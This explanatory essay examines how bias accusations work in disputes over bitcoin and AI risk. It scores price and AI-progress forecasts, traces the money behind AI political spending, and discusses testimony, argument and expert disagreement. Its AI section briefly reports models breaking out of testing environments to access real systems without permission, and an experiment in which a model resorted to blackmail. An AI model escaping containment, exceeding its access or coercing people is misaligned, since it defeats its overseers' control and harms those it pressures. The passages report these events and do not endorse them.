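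An essay by the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, makes both points with numbers, so they are easier to test, and it is right about one of them. Bindseil and Schaaf call bitcoin wealth unusually concentrated partly because miners and exchanges hold so much of it. The essay replies that exchanges mostly hold coins for their customers. Coinbase, for example, held about a million coins but owned only about 10,000. Bitcoin could still be very concentrated among those customers, but the exchanges' holdings are not evidence of that.

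The essay's other argument concerns migrants who send money home. It assumes 2 million transfers a day, each costing $30 through banks or $1 through bitcoin, so bitcoin would save

2 million × 365 × $29 ≈ $21 billion a year

The multiplication is correct, but bitcoin can record only about 600,000 payments a day. The essay assumes more than three times that many transfers, and it explains that users bid against each other for space, so the fee would not stay at $1. Senders and recipients would also pay to change ordinary money into bitcoin and back. Newer systems that settle payments outside the main record could carry more, but the essay calculated its savings from fees on the main record. Both this advocate's argument and the 2018 climate projection required bitcoin to carry far more payments than it can.

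The essay also says that two central bankers who call bitcoin a bubble deserve scepticism because they have a strong interest in "preserving their paradigm". That interest is a reason to check their argument, but readers could find its weak points, which are in its assumptions, without knowing who employed the writers.

### Scoring the forecasts

Bitcoin reached a record above $126,000 in October 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Bitcoin Drops to $56,085, a Two-Year Low, in Worst Month Since 2022* (2026). On 5 December 2026 it fell below $42,000, its lowest price since January 2024, according to *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* (Cabral, 2026). The table compares some well-known forecasts with what happened.

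| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Draper, investor and bitcoin holder (2018) | $250,000 by the end of 2022 | About $16,500 |
| PlanB, an anonymous analyst (2021) | $135,000 in December 2021 | About $46,000 at the end of the month |
| Analysts quoted by Bindseil and Schaaf (2024) | $80,000 to $90,000 if Donald Trump won the election | Passed $90,000 within a fortnight of his victory |
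| Standard Chartered, a bank (2024) | $200,000 by the end of 2025 | Under $90,000 |
| Cathie Wood, whose firm sells a bitcoin fund (2024) | $1 million by 2030 or sooner | Not yet due, but needs a 24-fold rise |
| Kenneth Rogoff, economist (2018) | More likely to be worth $100 than $100,000 in ten years | Passed $100,000 in December 2024 |
| Bindseil and Schaaf (2022) | Probably on "the road to irrelevance" | Rose from about $17,000 to $126,000, then fell to $42,000 |
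| Bindseil and Schaaf (2024) | Fair value zero, with no date | Fell from about $51,000 to $42,000 |

Most of the advocates' dated forecasts were much too high, and the critics expected a collapse that did not come. These examples are not a fair sample, because people remember extreme forecasts. Lists made by one side are not fair samples either. The website 99Bitcoins, which publishes guides for bitcoin buyers, has collected more than 400 "obituaries" for bitcoin, few of which have a deadline. The list includes a critic who said in 2018 that bitcoin would eventually be worthless, although nobody can yet prove him wrong.

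How well the ECB officials' two verdicts hold up depends on when they are judged. Both looked foolish in October 2025. Fourteen months later, a reader who had stayed out because of the 2022 article would still have missed a gain of about 150 per cent, but one who had stayed out because of the 2024 article would have avoided a loss of nearly a fifth.

A falling price does not prove that critics were right about why it would fall. Cabral's report links the latest crash to fears that AI could break the encryption that protects bitcoin. Inquisitr's report links it to a warning from the US National Security Agency, although US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A $6.3 billion breach at the exchange Binance had already started a decline in October. Most critics had instead argued that bitcoin produces no income. They may still be right about that, but people who predict a crash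 without giving a date can cite any crash as support.

The forecasters who were wrong gave the kinds of explanation that Tetlock had collected from political experts. Draper said his timing was off and gave himself another six months. In August 2025, Rogoff publicly asked himself what he had missed. He answered that he had been too optimistic about the United States adopting sensible regulation and had underestimated demand for bitcoin in the underground economy. He deserves credit for raising his failure himself, and in the second answer he admits a real error, but in the first he blames other people for not behaving as he thought they should.

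### Slogans and badges

In December 2013, as bitcoin's price was crashing, a user of an online forum misspelled "holding" and announced that he was "hodling". He explained that he was a bad trader who would only lose money by trying to time the market, and for someone like him holding was reasonable. Holders later made HODL a slogan meaning that a loyal supporter does not sell, whatever the news. In 2021 only 4 per cent of the owners in Weber and colleagues' survey planned to sell, and 41 per cent wanted to own more. The slogan may not have influenced them, since people who expect a 22 per cent return have little reason to sell.

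Other slogans are about outsiders. Holders call people who own no cryptocurrency "nocoiners", a label that No BS Bitcoin's *ECB Economists* used in its headline about the ECB paper. The label treats not owning cryptocurrency as an identity and suggests that non-owners speak from envy. Supporters often reply to sceptics with "Have fun staying poor", which predicts that they will regret their view instead of addressing their argument. In early 2021 supporters also began adding laser eyes to their profile pictures, to be kept until bitcoin's price reached $100,000. It did not reach that price until December 2024, and anyone who removed the eyes earlier was visibly giving up on the group's shared forecast.

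The religious language is partly a joke. Because Larsen funded the campaign against mining, the head of a cryptocurrency research company called him "Judas". Speaking for the "Bitcoin High Priesthood", the investor Nic Carter rejected the campaign's request. His joke was also an argument against the idea that a small group controls bitcoin.

Critics also use dismissive labels. The investor Warren Buffett called bitcoin "probably rat poison squared", and Bindseil and Schaaf compared the new bitcoin funds to the naked emperor's new clothes. The journalist Zeke Faux likened believers to members of a cult who see everything as evidence that bitcoin will rise. Faux had a point about some holders, but calling people a cult also gives critics a reason not to answer them. Similarly, a supporter who thinks central bankers are "freaking out" about losing control has a reason not to read their paper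 closely.

In 2024 Trump, a former critic of cryptocurrency, promised the Libertarian Party's convention that he would keep Senator "Elizabeth Warren and her goons" away from people's bitcoin. He spoke of 50 million American holders, but a Federal Reserve survey suggests that about 7 per cent of adults, or roughly 18 million people, held or used cryptocurrency in 2023. Weber and colleagues found that in 2021 Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to own it, after adjusting for age, income and other differences. Trump was therefore courting a group that did not yet belong to either party, and holders who joined his side had a political loyalty to defend as well as their loyalty to cryptocurrency.

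## How do both sides use charges of bias in the argument over artificial intelligence?

Sellers of a technology usually play down its dangers, but some of the most alarming warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) come from the people who build it. Sceptics often say these warnings are a kind of advertising, spread by people who own shares in AI companies. Those who give the warnings reply that the sceptics are defending an industry that does not want rules. There is some evidence for both charges.

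### A resignation and the reply to it

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, and Coxon had previously worked for its main rival, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and "gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). That summer both companies had announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and accessed real computer systems without permission.

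Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Dozens of members of the US Congress called for action.

In *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, Ough (2026) sets out the sceptics' argument that Anthropic and OpenAI benefit from fears about AI. Sceptics say frightening claims excite investors and lead to regulation, which the big companies can influence until new competitors can't afford to comply. The researcher Parker Thayer saw the episode as the start of a public relations operation to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion", and Elon Musk replied that it was a long-prepared "psy op".

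Musk owns an AI company that competes with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Within days he had changed his position. According to Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, he said on 14 September that people should believe the many Anthropic and OpenAI staff who called their companies' models very dangerous. A competitor can gain by calling his rivals' warnings fake or by calling their products dangerous, so Musk's stake does not explain why he moved from one to the other.

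Thayer's evidence was that people who fear extinction from AI had spread Coxon's posts in the first few minutes. He said these people and the AI companies belonged to the same funding networks, and he found it suspicious that a radical bill to restrict AI appeared so soon afterwards. But people who have worried about AI for years follow one another and would quickly share a post they agreed with, even if nobody had planned it. The summer's escapes from testing environments could have prompted both the resignation and the bill. Messages or payments showing that the campaign was arranged in advance would be much stronger evidence.

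The charge predates Coxon's resignation. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes, as Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*.

After Coxon resigned, critics also attacked METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an essay asking the leading companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as their own employees. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) calls METR Anthropic's favoured evaluator. It objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half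 its funding from the US government. The foundation has long campaigned against what it calls the censorship industry, and it compares AI evaluators to the disinformation researchers it opposed before. These complaints are about METR's politics and partners, but a better test of its independence would be whether its measurements differ from other testers' in the direction Anthropic would like.

### Who pays for each side

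Much of the money in the US argument over AI comes from a few very rich people, some of whom invest in the companies they want to regulate. The table shows the best-known funders. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates.

| Group | What it supports | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, a network of super PACs | Blocking state rules on AI | More than $100 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Ron Conway |
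| Public First, a rival network | Tighter rules than Leading the Future wants | Donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million |
| Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder | Research and campaigning on AI risk, among other causes | Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an investor in Anthropic |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Work on AI risk | Partly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic |

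Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the nonprofit does not spend it on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Thayer is right that Moskovitz and Tallinn own shares in Anthropic. They say they invested to help steer a company that promised to be more careful than OpenAI. Both funded work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, so the shares cannot explain why they started, just as money from the gas industry cannot explain why the Sierra Club began campaigning against coal. The shares could still affect which proposals they fund. Rules that Anthropic already meets might make its shares more valuable, but a ban on superintelligence would probably make them worth much less. A funder whose judgment was biased by these shares would favour moderate rules over a ban.

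Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 elections. That total includes donors on both sides, so it does not show how much the industry spent against regulation. The super PAC networks of Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state lawmaker who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future and its affiliates spent $8.2 million opposing him. If the two counts cover the same groups, Public First's network spent about $13 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation"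 of AI companies.

Some of the advertising was not about AI, so voters would have struggled to take the funders' stake in AI into account when judging it. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes several examples, including an advertisement that praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, and another that praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Cryptocurrency companies had used the same method in 2024.

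Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, and that Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Public First had an obvious interest in that interpretation. Candidates lose for many reasons, and the results alone cannot show how many voters were thinking about AI.

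### Paid posts and claims of coordination

Both sides have also paid people to make their case online. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group focused on AI risks, spent $8 million on a campaign that included ads in which mothers talked about their children's suicides. The campaign recruited construction workers, teachers, parents and veterans to appear as ordinary people. On the other side, Build American AI, a group linked to Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, offered creators $5,000 for an optimistic post about AI.

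On 5 September, three days before Coxon resigned, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder told her online audience that a lobbying firm had offered her money to say that AI would destroy humanity. She said the firm would not name its client and had already written the script, chosen the papers she should cite and decided how frightened she should look. She refused. Nobody has identified the client, so her account shows that someone was offering to pay for such statements, but not who or how often.

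The evidence about posts that favour the industry is more detailed. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced links that a marketing firm, Urban Legend, appeared to use to count clicks, and found that the firm had probably paid more than 80 influencers to promote AI-related articles in at least two dozen campaigns. Most of the posts did not disclose a payment. Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI, and many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI for being "woke". The links are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns but weaker evidence of who hired it. One post named Build American AI. Others promoted articles that suited the chipmaker Nvidia, but that does not prove that Nvidia paid.

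Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a group that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies, so it also has a position to defend. In another Model Republic article, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) examined the attacks that followed Coxon's resignation. Using keyword searches and AI tools, he collected over 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling safety advocates a "doomer cult" or linking them to the "woke left". All nine increased sharply just after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House.

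Johnston concluded that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign applies to the accusers as much as to their targets. He acknowledged that safety groups are also well funded and that some of the busiest critics had no known industry ties, including a few on the left who thought the warnings were hype. His evidence has the same weakness as Thayer's, because people who sincerely oppose regulation would respond to the same news at the same time, just as people who fear AI would share Coxon's post. Johnston also found his accounts by searching for the attacks, so his data cannot show how much of the scepticism about AI risk came from people with a stake. A fairer comparison would apply the same searches and the same definition of a tie to both sides.

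### Do warnings help the companies raise money?

If warnings are meant to excite investors, they should come mainly from people who gain when a company's value rises, and they should make its products look impressive. Some warnings fit this pattern well. In September both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote in his essay that AI models might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, and Legum found no substantive sign that Anthropic was slowing its own work. In announcing a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic said that its AI had become dangerously capable and gave a price for access on the same page. But according to Huxiu, only 12 organisations could buy access, and a company interested only in sales would presumably have sold it to more customers.

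The charge fits Coxon much less well. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, and added, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." A person trying to profit from the company's value would have waited. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so if warnings raise valuations, he could profit from frightening people about it. But his post accused OpenAI of behaving irresponsibly, which would more naturally put investors off.

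Hubinger's reply is also hard for the theory to explain, because a company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to want a senior researcher to tell the public that it has no plan. A defender could answer that even this makes the technology sound powerful. But if praise, criticism and admissions of failure all count as marketing, no warning could count against the theory.

Resignations are not a fair sample of opinion inside the companies, because employees who aren't worried have no reason to resign in public. Coxon also has a well-known position to defend. But the concern isn't limited to people who leave. Johnston reports that in July, before Coxon's post, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed developing ways to control the pace of AI.

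None of this directly tests whether warnings make investors more eager. Once a company's shares trade publicly, researchers could compare the share price before and after its executives' warnings, as others have done with promoters' tweets about cryptocurrency. They would need to separate the effect of the warnings from that of new products, which companies often announce at the same time.

Companies' warnings can also become more alarming as other people repeat them. In one Anthropic experiment, a model resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of trials after researchers had closed off its acceptable options. The company reported a rate of zero in a normal setting and said nobody had seen the behaviour in real use. Huxiu found that headlines and short videos usually left this out. Campaigners may omit such details because they want to protect people, as Cope and Allison suspected of researchers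 on sugary drinks, but a frightening number also attracts more readers.

Coxon suggested a more plausible source of bias. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety so far, but he feared that competition would force companies to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. On this account, employees sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, but motivated reasoning leads them to conclude that their own company must therefore build it first. That conclusion lets them keep their jobs and shares while still thinking well of themselves. It could also be correct, if a less careful company would otherwise build it first.

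### Do the companies want rules that shut out rivals?

If AI companies issue warnings in order to get regulation, they should be lobbying for it, but much of the industry has done the opposite. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz that spent money to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who proposed them. The theory that the warnings are meant to bring regulation therefore fails for a large part of the industry, including people at the top of one of the two companies that Coxon criticised.

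A company does not always have a single view, either. At the end of September the public learned that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI's staff objected. By October the network had even spent $200,000 to support a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin, whose newsletter is sympathetic to the safety groups, attribute the network's troubles partly to failing to foresee how strongly voters would want regulation.

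The theory fits Anthropic better, since the company and its chief executive have funded groups that want tighter rules. In July 2026 Nvidia organised a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run as a cheap alternative to buying access from Anthropic. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic was the only major company not to sign. Mike Masnick, who writes about technology policy, accused it of opposing a ban on open-weight models while wanting to ban everything that makes them good. In Yandle's terms, Anthropic could be the bootlegger and the safety campaigners the Baptists.

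But Anthropic's stated fears lead to the same position, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Nvidia has an interest too, since people who run open-weight models need chips. A better test of Anthropic's sincerity is whether it supports rules that would burden it more than its smaller rivals. Amodei's essay asked the leading companies to accept outside evaluators and agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which would mostly restrict them. Legum called the proposals relatively toothless, and a company can safely propose limits that it expects nobody to adopt. Anthropic would provide stronger evidence by accepting a burdensome limit before its competitors did.

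### Who forecast AI progress best?

Part of the dispute is whether companies exaggerate what AI can do, and old forecasts can help settle that. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months.

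The table includes some of the forecasts Todd scored. FrontierMath tests very difficult mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
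| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

AI company leaders had a strong financial reason to be optimistic, but their forecasts were still closer to the truth than those of superforecasters, who had no such reason. The leaders also had inside information about unreleased models and could decide how much to spend on improving them. In contrast, bitcoin holders' forecasts for specific dates were mostly much too high.

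The underestimates do not need a motive to explain them. Todd says he failed to appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. If a score doubles every six months, it goes from 2 per cent to

2 × 2⁴ = 32 per cent

in two years. Someone who saw it rise from 2 to 4 and expected another two points every six months would forecast only 10 per cent. Many forecasters also expected the unusually fast progress of 2024 to slow down, and it did not. Because so many of their answers depended on that one question, a dozen wrong forecasts are not a dozen independent signs of poor judgment.

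Other evidence partly supports Todd. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that the median expert expected 14 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, but a model reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute's earlier research also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked a different survey, in which people forecast scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. Forecasts for two other tests were fairly close. The one clear miss was a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62 per cent and the result was 82. "Almost everyone" is therefore too strong, at least for forecasts one year ahead.

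The comparison with company leaders is also the least exact part of Todd's scoring. Superforecasters answered fixed questions with numbers, whereas leaders mostly made looser public statements, so deciding what they predicted and when it came true takes judgment. Eighteen months of rapid progress also favours optimists of any kind. The scoring would need to cover a slowdown as well to show that the leaders are better forecasters in general.

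Todd has his own stake in the result. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on risks from AI and has received much of its funding from Moskovitz's foundation. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. The new results support that article. He does report his own failures, such as giving AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a famous mathematical problem by the end of 2027. But most of these failures make his original argument look too modest, which makes them easier to admit. One forecast, a median of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. He gives the numbers, so readers who distrust him can check most of his claims.

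The results count against the view that companies were inventing AI's abilities to impress investors. They don't show that company leaders are right about the benefits, because some of the people most alarmed by AI also predicted its progress well. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances dangerously fast, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace. Test scores also don't show how AI will affect society. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that they were right, but nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in the same way.

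### What the two sides disagree about

Charges of bias suggest that the accused side would change its mind if it were honest. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked instead at the reasons people gave. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the premises behind each, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a belief about causes, a definition or a value judgment. Two people checked the results for 30 of the speakers.

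The team then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker on the same subject, and asked whether one person could consistently hold both.

| Subject | Optimistic conclusions | Pessimistic conclusions | Pairs that contradict each other | Main sources of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 87 | 106 | 82% | Causes and forecasts |
| Jobs | 66 | 36 | 37% | Causes and forecasts |
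| Human relationships | 36 | 29 | 26% | Values and definitions matter much more |

Nearly two-thirds of the pairs on jobs did not conflict. An optimist who expects AI to make the economy richer and a pessimist who expects many people to lose their jobs can both be right.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both considered human extinction unacceptable and agreed about what AI could currently do. They disagreed about how quickly it would improve and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun compared protection against manipulative AI to a spam filter, and expected defences to improve along with attacks. Yampolskiy thought guaranteeing permanent safety was like writing the most complex software ever with no errors for a century. LeCun worked for Meta, which sells AI products, and Yampolskiy has publicly committed himself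 to the view that nobody can control superintelligence. These facts give a listener reason to suspect both men of bias, but they don't show whether people could recover from AI failures.

A charge of bias can also miss what a dispute is about. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, cited research showing that AI companions reduce loneliness. A critic might dismiss this because she profits from selling them. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman accepted the measurements but questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner was the kind of good that mattered, so better evidence from an independent researcher would not have settled their disagreement.

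The study covers the guests of one podcast, who are not typical of the public, and its language models had to infer many premises that speakers left unstated. Koçak and colleagues also make no claim about why people hold their views, so a guest's reasons could be sincere, motivated or invented for the occasion. Experts from opposing sides who worked together for months also found that they differed mainly over causes and forecasts, and they moved little closer to agreement. Uncertainty about these questions leaves both sides plenty of room for bias. But unlike disagreements over values, some of these can be tested, for example by checking whether AI models still evade controls after developers have tried to stop them.

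## Is a speaker's motive a reason to reject the argument?

Eugenia Kuyda's company sells AI companions, which is a good reason not to take her word that they reduce loneliness. But the research she cited is no stronger or weaker because she cited it. How much a motive matters depends on whether the speaker is asking for trust or offering reasons that the listener can check.

### Testimony and argument

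Testimony is a statement that a speaker asks others to believe on their word, such as "Trust me, it is safe." Its value as evidence depends on how honest, well informed and careful the speaker is. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gives the example of a man resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The man has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A motive to lie, or to deceive oneself, weakens testimony for a similar reason, though usually by less.

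An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Suppose every battery of a certain type can catch fire, and a company's cars use that type. It follows that the batteries in those cars can catch fire, whether the person making the argument is a safety inspector or a competitor who hopes to ruin the company.

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Chesapeake Energy, a gas company, helped fund the Sierra Club's campaign against coal, but power-plant pollution was still killing people. Logic textbooks usually call the related mistake of rejecting an argument because of the arguer's job, investments or other circumstances "circumstantial ad hominem". The philosopher Douglas Walton used that name more narrowly, for the charge that a speaker's own conduct contradicts the argument, as when a parent who smokes tells a child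 not to. He treated the charge of bias as a separate type. Walton thought both charges could be reasonable, for example when a lawyer cross-examines a witness, but that it was a mistake to treat them as refutations.

In a book excerpted in Princeton Alumni Weekly, the philosopher Thomas Kelly gives the example of Plato, who argued that philosophers are the people most likely to have true courage. Readers naturally suspect Plato of bias, although he gave a complicated argument for his view. Their suspicion is a good reason to examine the argument closely, but it does not show that a premise is false or a step is bad.

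### When the argument is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, explained in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) why a good enough argument can make facts about the speaker irrelevant. He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each making a surprising claim about rocks. At first, a listener should trust the geologist far more. If both then present equally good technical cases, and their references check out, the geologist keeps only a small advantage. But if one speaker has a much better argument than the other, learning that their credentials are equal does little to close the gap.

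Yudkowsky compares this to a garden path. A sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the path is slippery 90 per cent of the time that it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should think there is a 9 per cent chance that the path is slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should think the chance is 90 per cent, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. Night affected the path only through the sprinkler. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B,

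P(slippery | sprinkler, night) = P(slippery | sprinkler)

Similarly, an expert's opinion is evidence for a claim because good reasons for the claim tend to persuade experts. Once a listener has those reasons,

P(claim is true | argument, speaker) = P(claim is true | argument)

Yudkowsky wrote about authority, but a motive is also a fact about the speaker, so the same reasoning covers it.

He accepts that the second equation is never exactly true in practice. An expert is more likely to know of evidence against a claim, and judging one step of an argument may take decades of experience. A listener who can't follow the argument at all has to rely on the speaker's word.

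A speaker's motive matters in two further ways. If the listener can't check a premise, accepting it means taking the speaker's word for it, and the motive bears on it as it would on any other testimony. The speaker may also have left out evidence. Suppose ten equally good studies have tested a food additive and five found harm, but the manufacturer presents only the other five. A listener who examined those five would find nothing wrong with them. If a neutral scientist had presented them as the only studies in existence, they would be strong evidence that the additive was safe. They are weaker evidence coming from the manufacturer, which would have presented the same five whatever the others had found.

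Leaving out evidence can mislead people even when no speaker is biased. Nathan Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes that a sensible juror knows lawyers pick experts who will help their side. The juror may therefore give an expert's opinion less weight without thinking the expert's judgment is distorted.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

Most people who follow a dispute over a technology can check only a little of the argument. Goldman calls such a person a novice and asks how a novice could reasonably trust one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and past record.

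Even a novice who can't judge the technical premises can learn something from a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows the subject better. Goldman warns against relying on quick and confident delivery, because people can be coached in it.

Counting experts is less useful than it seems, because some may only be repeating others. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Goldman shows that when two experts endorse a claim, their combined ratio is the first expert's ratio multiplied by

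P(second agrees | first agrees, claim true) / P(second agrees | first agrees, claim false)

Suppose the first expert is three times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. If the second expert follows the first 80 per cent of the time regardless of the truth, the likelihood ratio for the two endorsements together is 3 × 0.8/0.8 = 3, so the second adds nothing. If the second expert instead checks the evidence, and would agree 80 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 40 per cent when it is false, the combined ratio is 3 × 0.8/0.4 = 6. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea but disputes the general principle behind Goldman's argument. One reason to doubt the principle is that a follower may have chosen carefully whom to follow, in which case the follower's agreement is some evidence about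 the leader.

Goldman thinks a novice may reasonably trust an unbiased expert over a biased one if the evidence of bias is excellent and the novice has no other reason to prefer either expert. He cites a study of new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Novices can also learn about an expert's interests more easily than they can get most other relevant information. Outsiders have much more difficulty detecting a bias shared by a whole field, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding.

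The best evidence of someone's expertise may be their past record. An ordinary person in 2001 could not have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Someone whose predictions keep coming true is probably an expert. Past records help in judging predictions about bitcoin prices and AI test scores, which become public, but help much less with claims about human extinction.

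*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that philosophers should give up looking for a solution like Goldman's. His tests are weak when both experts have good credentials, a stake in the answer and no record of predictions, as is common in disputes over new technologies.

### The same argument from a manufacturer and a rival

Suppose a company that makes driverless taxis tells a city council that they are safer than human drivers. Its taxis have driven 20 million miles and had 16 crashes that injured someone, or 0.8 per million miles. Human drivers in the city have 2 per million miles, so the company concludes that its taxis have 60 per cent fewer such crashes per mile. Now suppose a rival that runs taxis with human drivers presents the same argument.

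| Part of the argument | Can the council check it? | From the manufacturer | From the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 is 60 per cent less than 2 | Yes | Motive irrelevant | Motive irrelevant |
| Human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles | Yes, in police records | Motive irrelevant | Motive irrelevant |
| The driverless taxis had 16 in 20 million miles | No, only the company has full records | Knows the true number, but gains from a low one | Has no reason to flatter the taxis, but is probably repeating the company's number |
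| Nothing important is missing | Only in part | Has a reason to keep quiet about gaps | Has a reason to look for gaps and point them out |

Suppose two things are missing. The driverless taxis stay off the fastest roads and stop in bad weather, and human drivers have only 1 injury crash per million miles in those easier conditions. The company also left out four crashes that happened while an employee was steering a taxi remotely. Including these gives

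(16 + 4) / 20 = 1 crash per million miles

which is no better than the human drivers. The company's arithmetic was correct and its figure for human drivers was accurate, so checking those two steps would not have revealed either gap.

The rival's endorsement is therefore valuable mainly as evidence that a hostile search found no such gaps. It adds almost no support for the count of 16, because the rival copied that number, like Goldman's expert who always follows another. The council should also ask whether the rival loses anything by endorsing the taxis. If it plans to launch its own driverless fleet, it would gain from public confidence in the technology.

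The rival might instead attack the argument by pointing out that the taxis avoid bad weather. Its motive would be obvious, but the council could check the weather records and crash rates for itself. If the rival said only that it had heard the company was hiding crashes, the council would have to rely on the rival's word, and the motive would matter a great deal.

### What it takes to dismiss a dissenter as biased

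People often use bias to explain away disagreement, which Ballantyne calls debunking. On his account, the debunker must have reason to believe that a particular person is biased about a particular question, and can then conclude that the person's opinion deserves less weight. The second step is usually easy, so most of his paper is about the first, and he considers four ways to justify it.

| Reason for thinking a dissenter biased | What the debunker must know | Main problem |
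|---|---|---|
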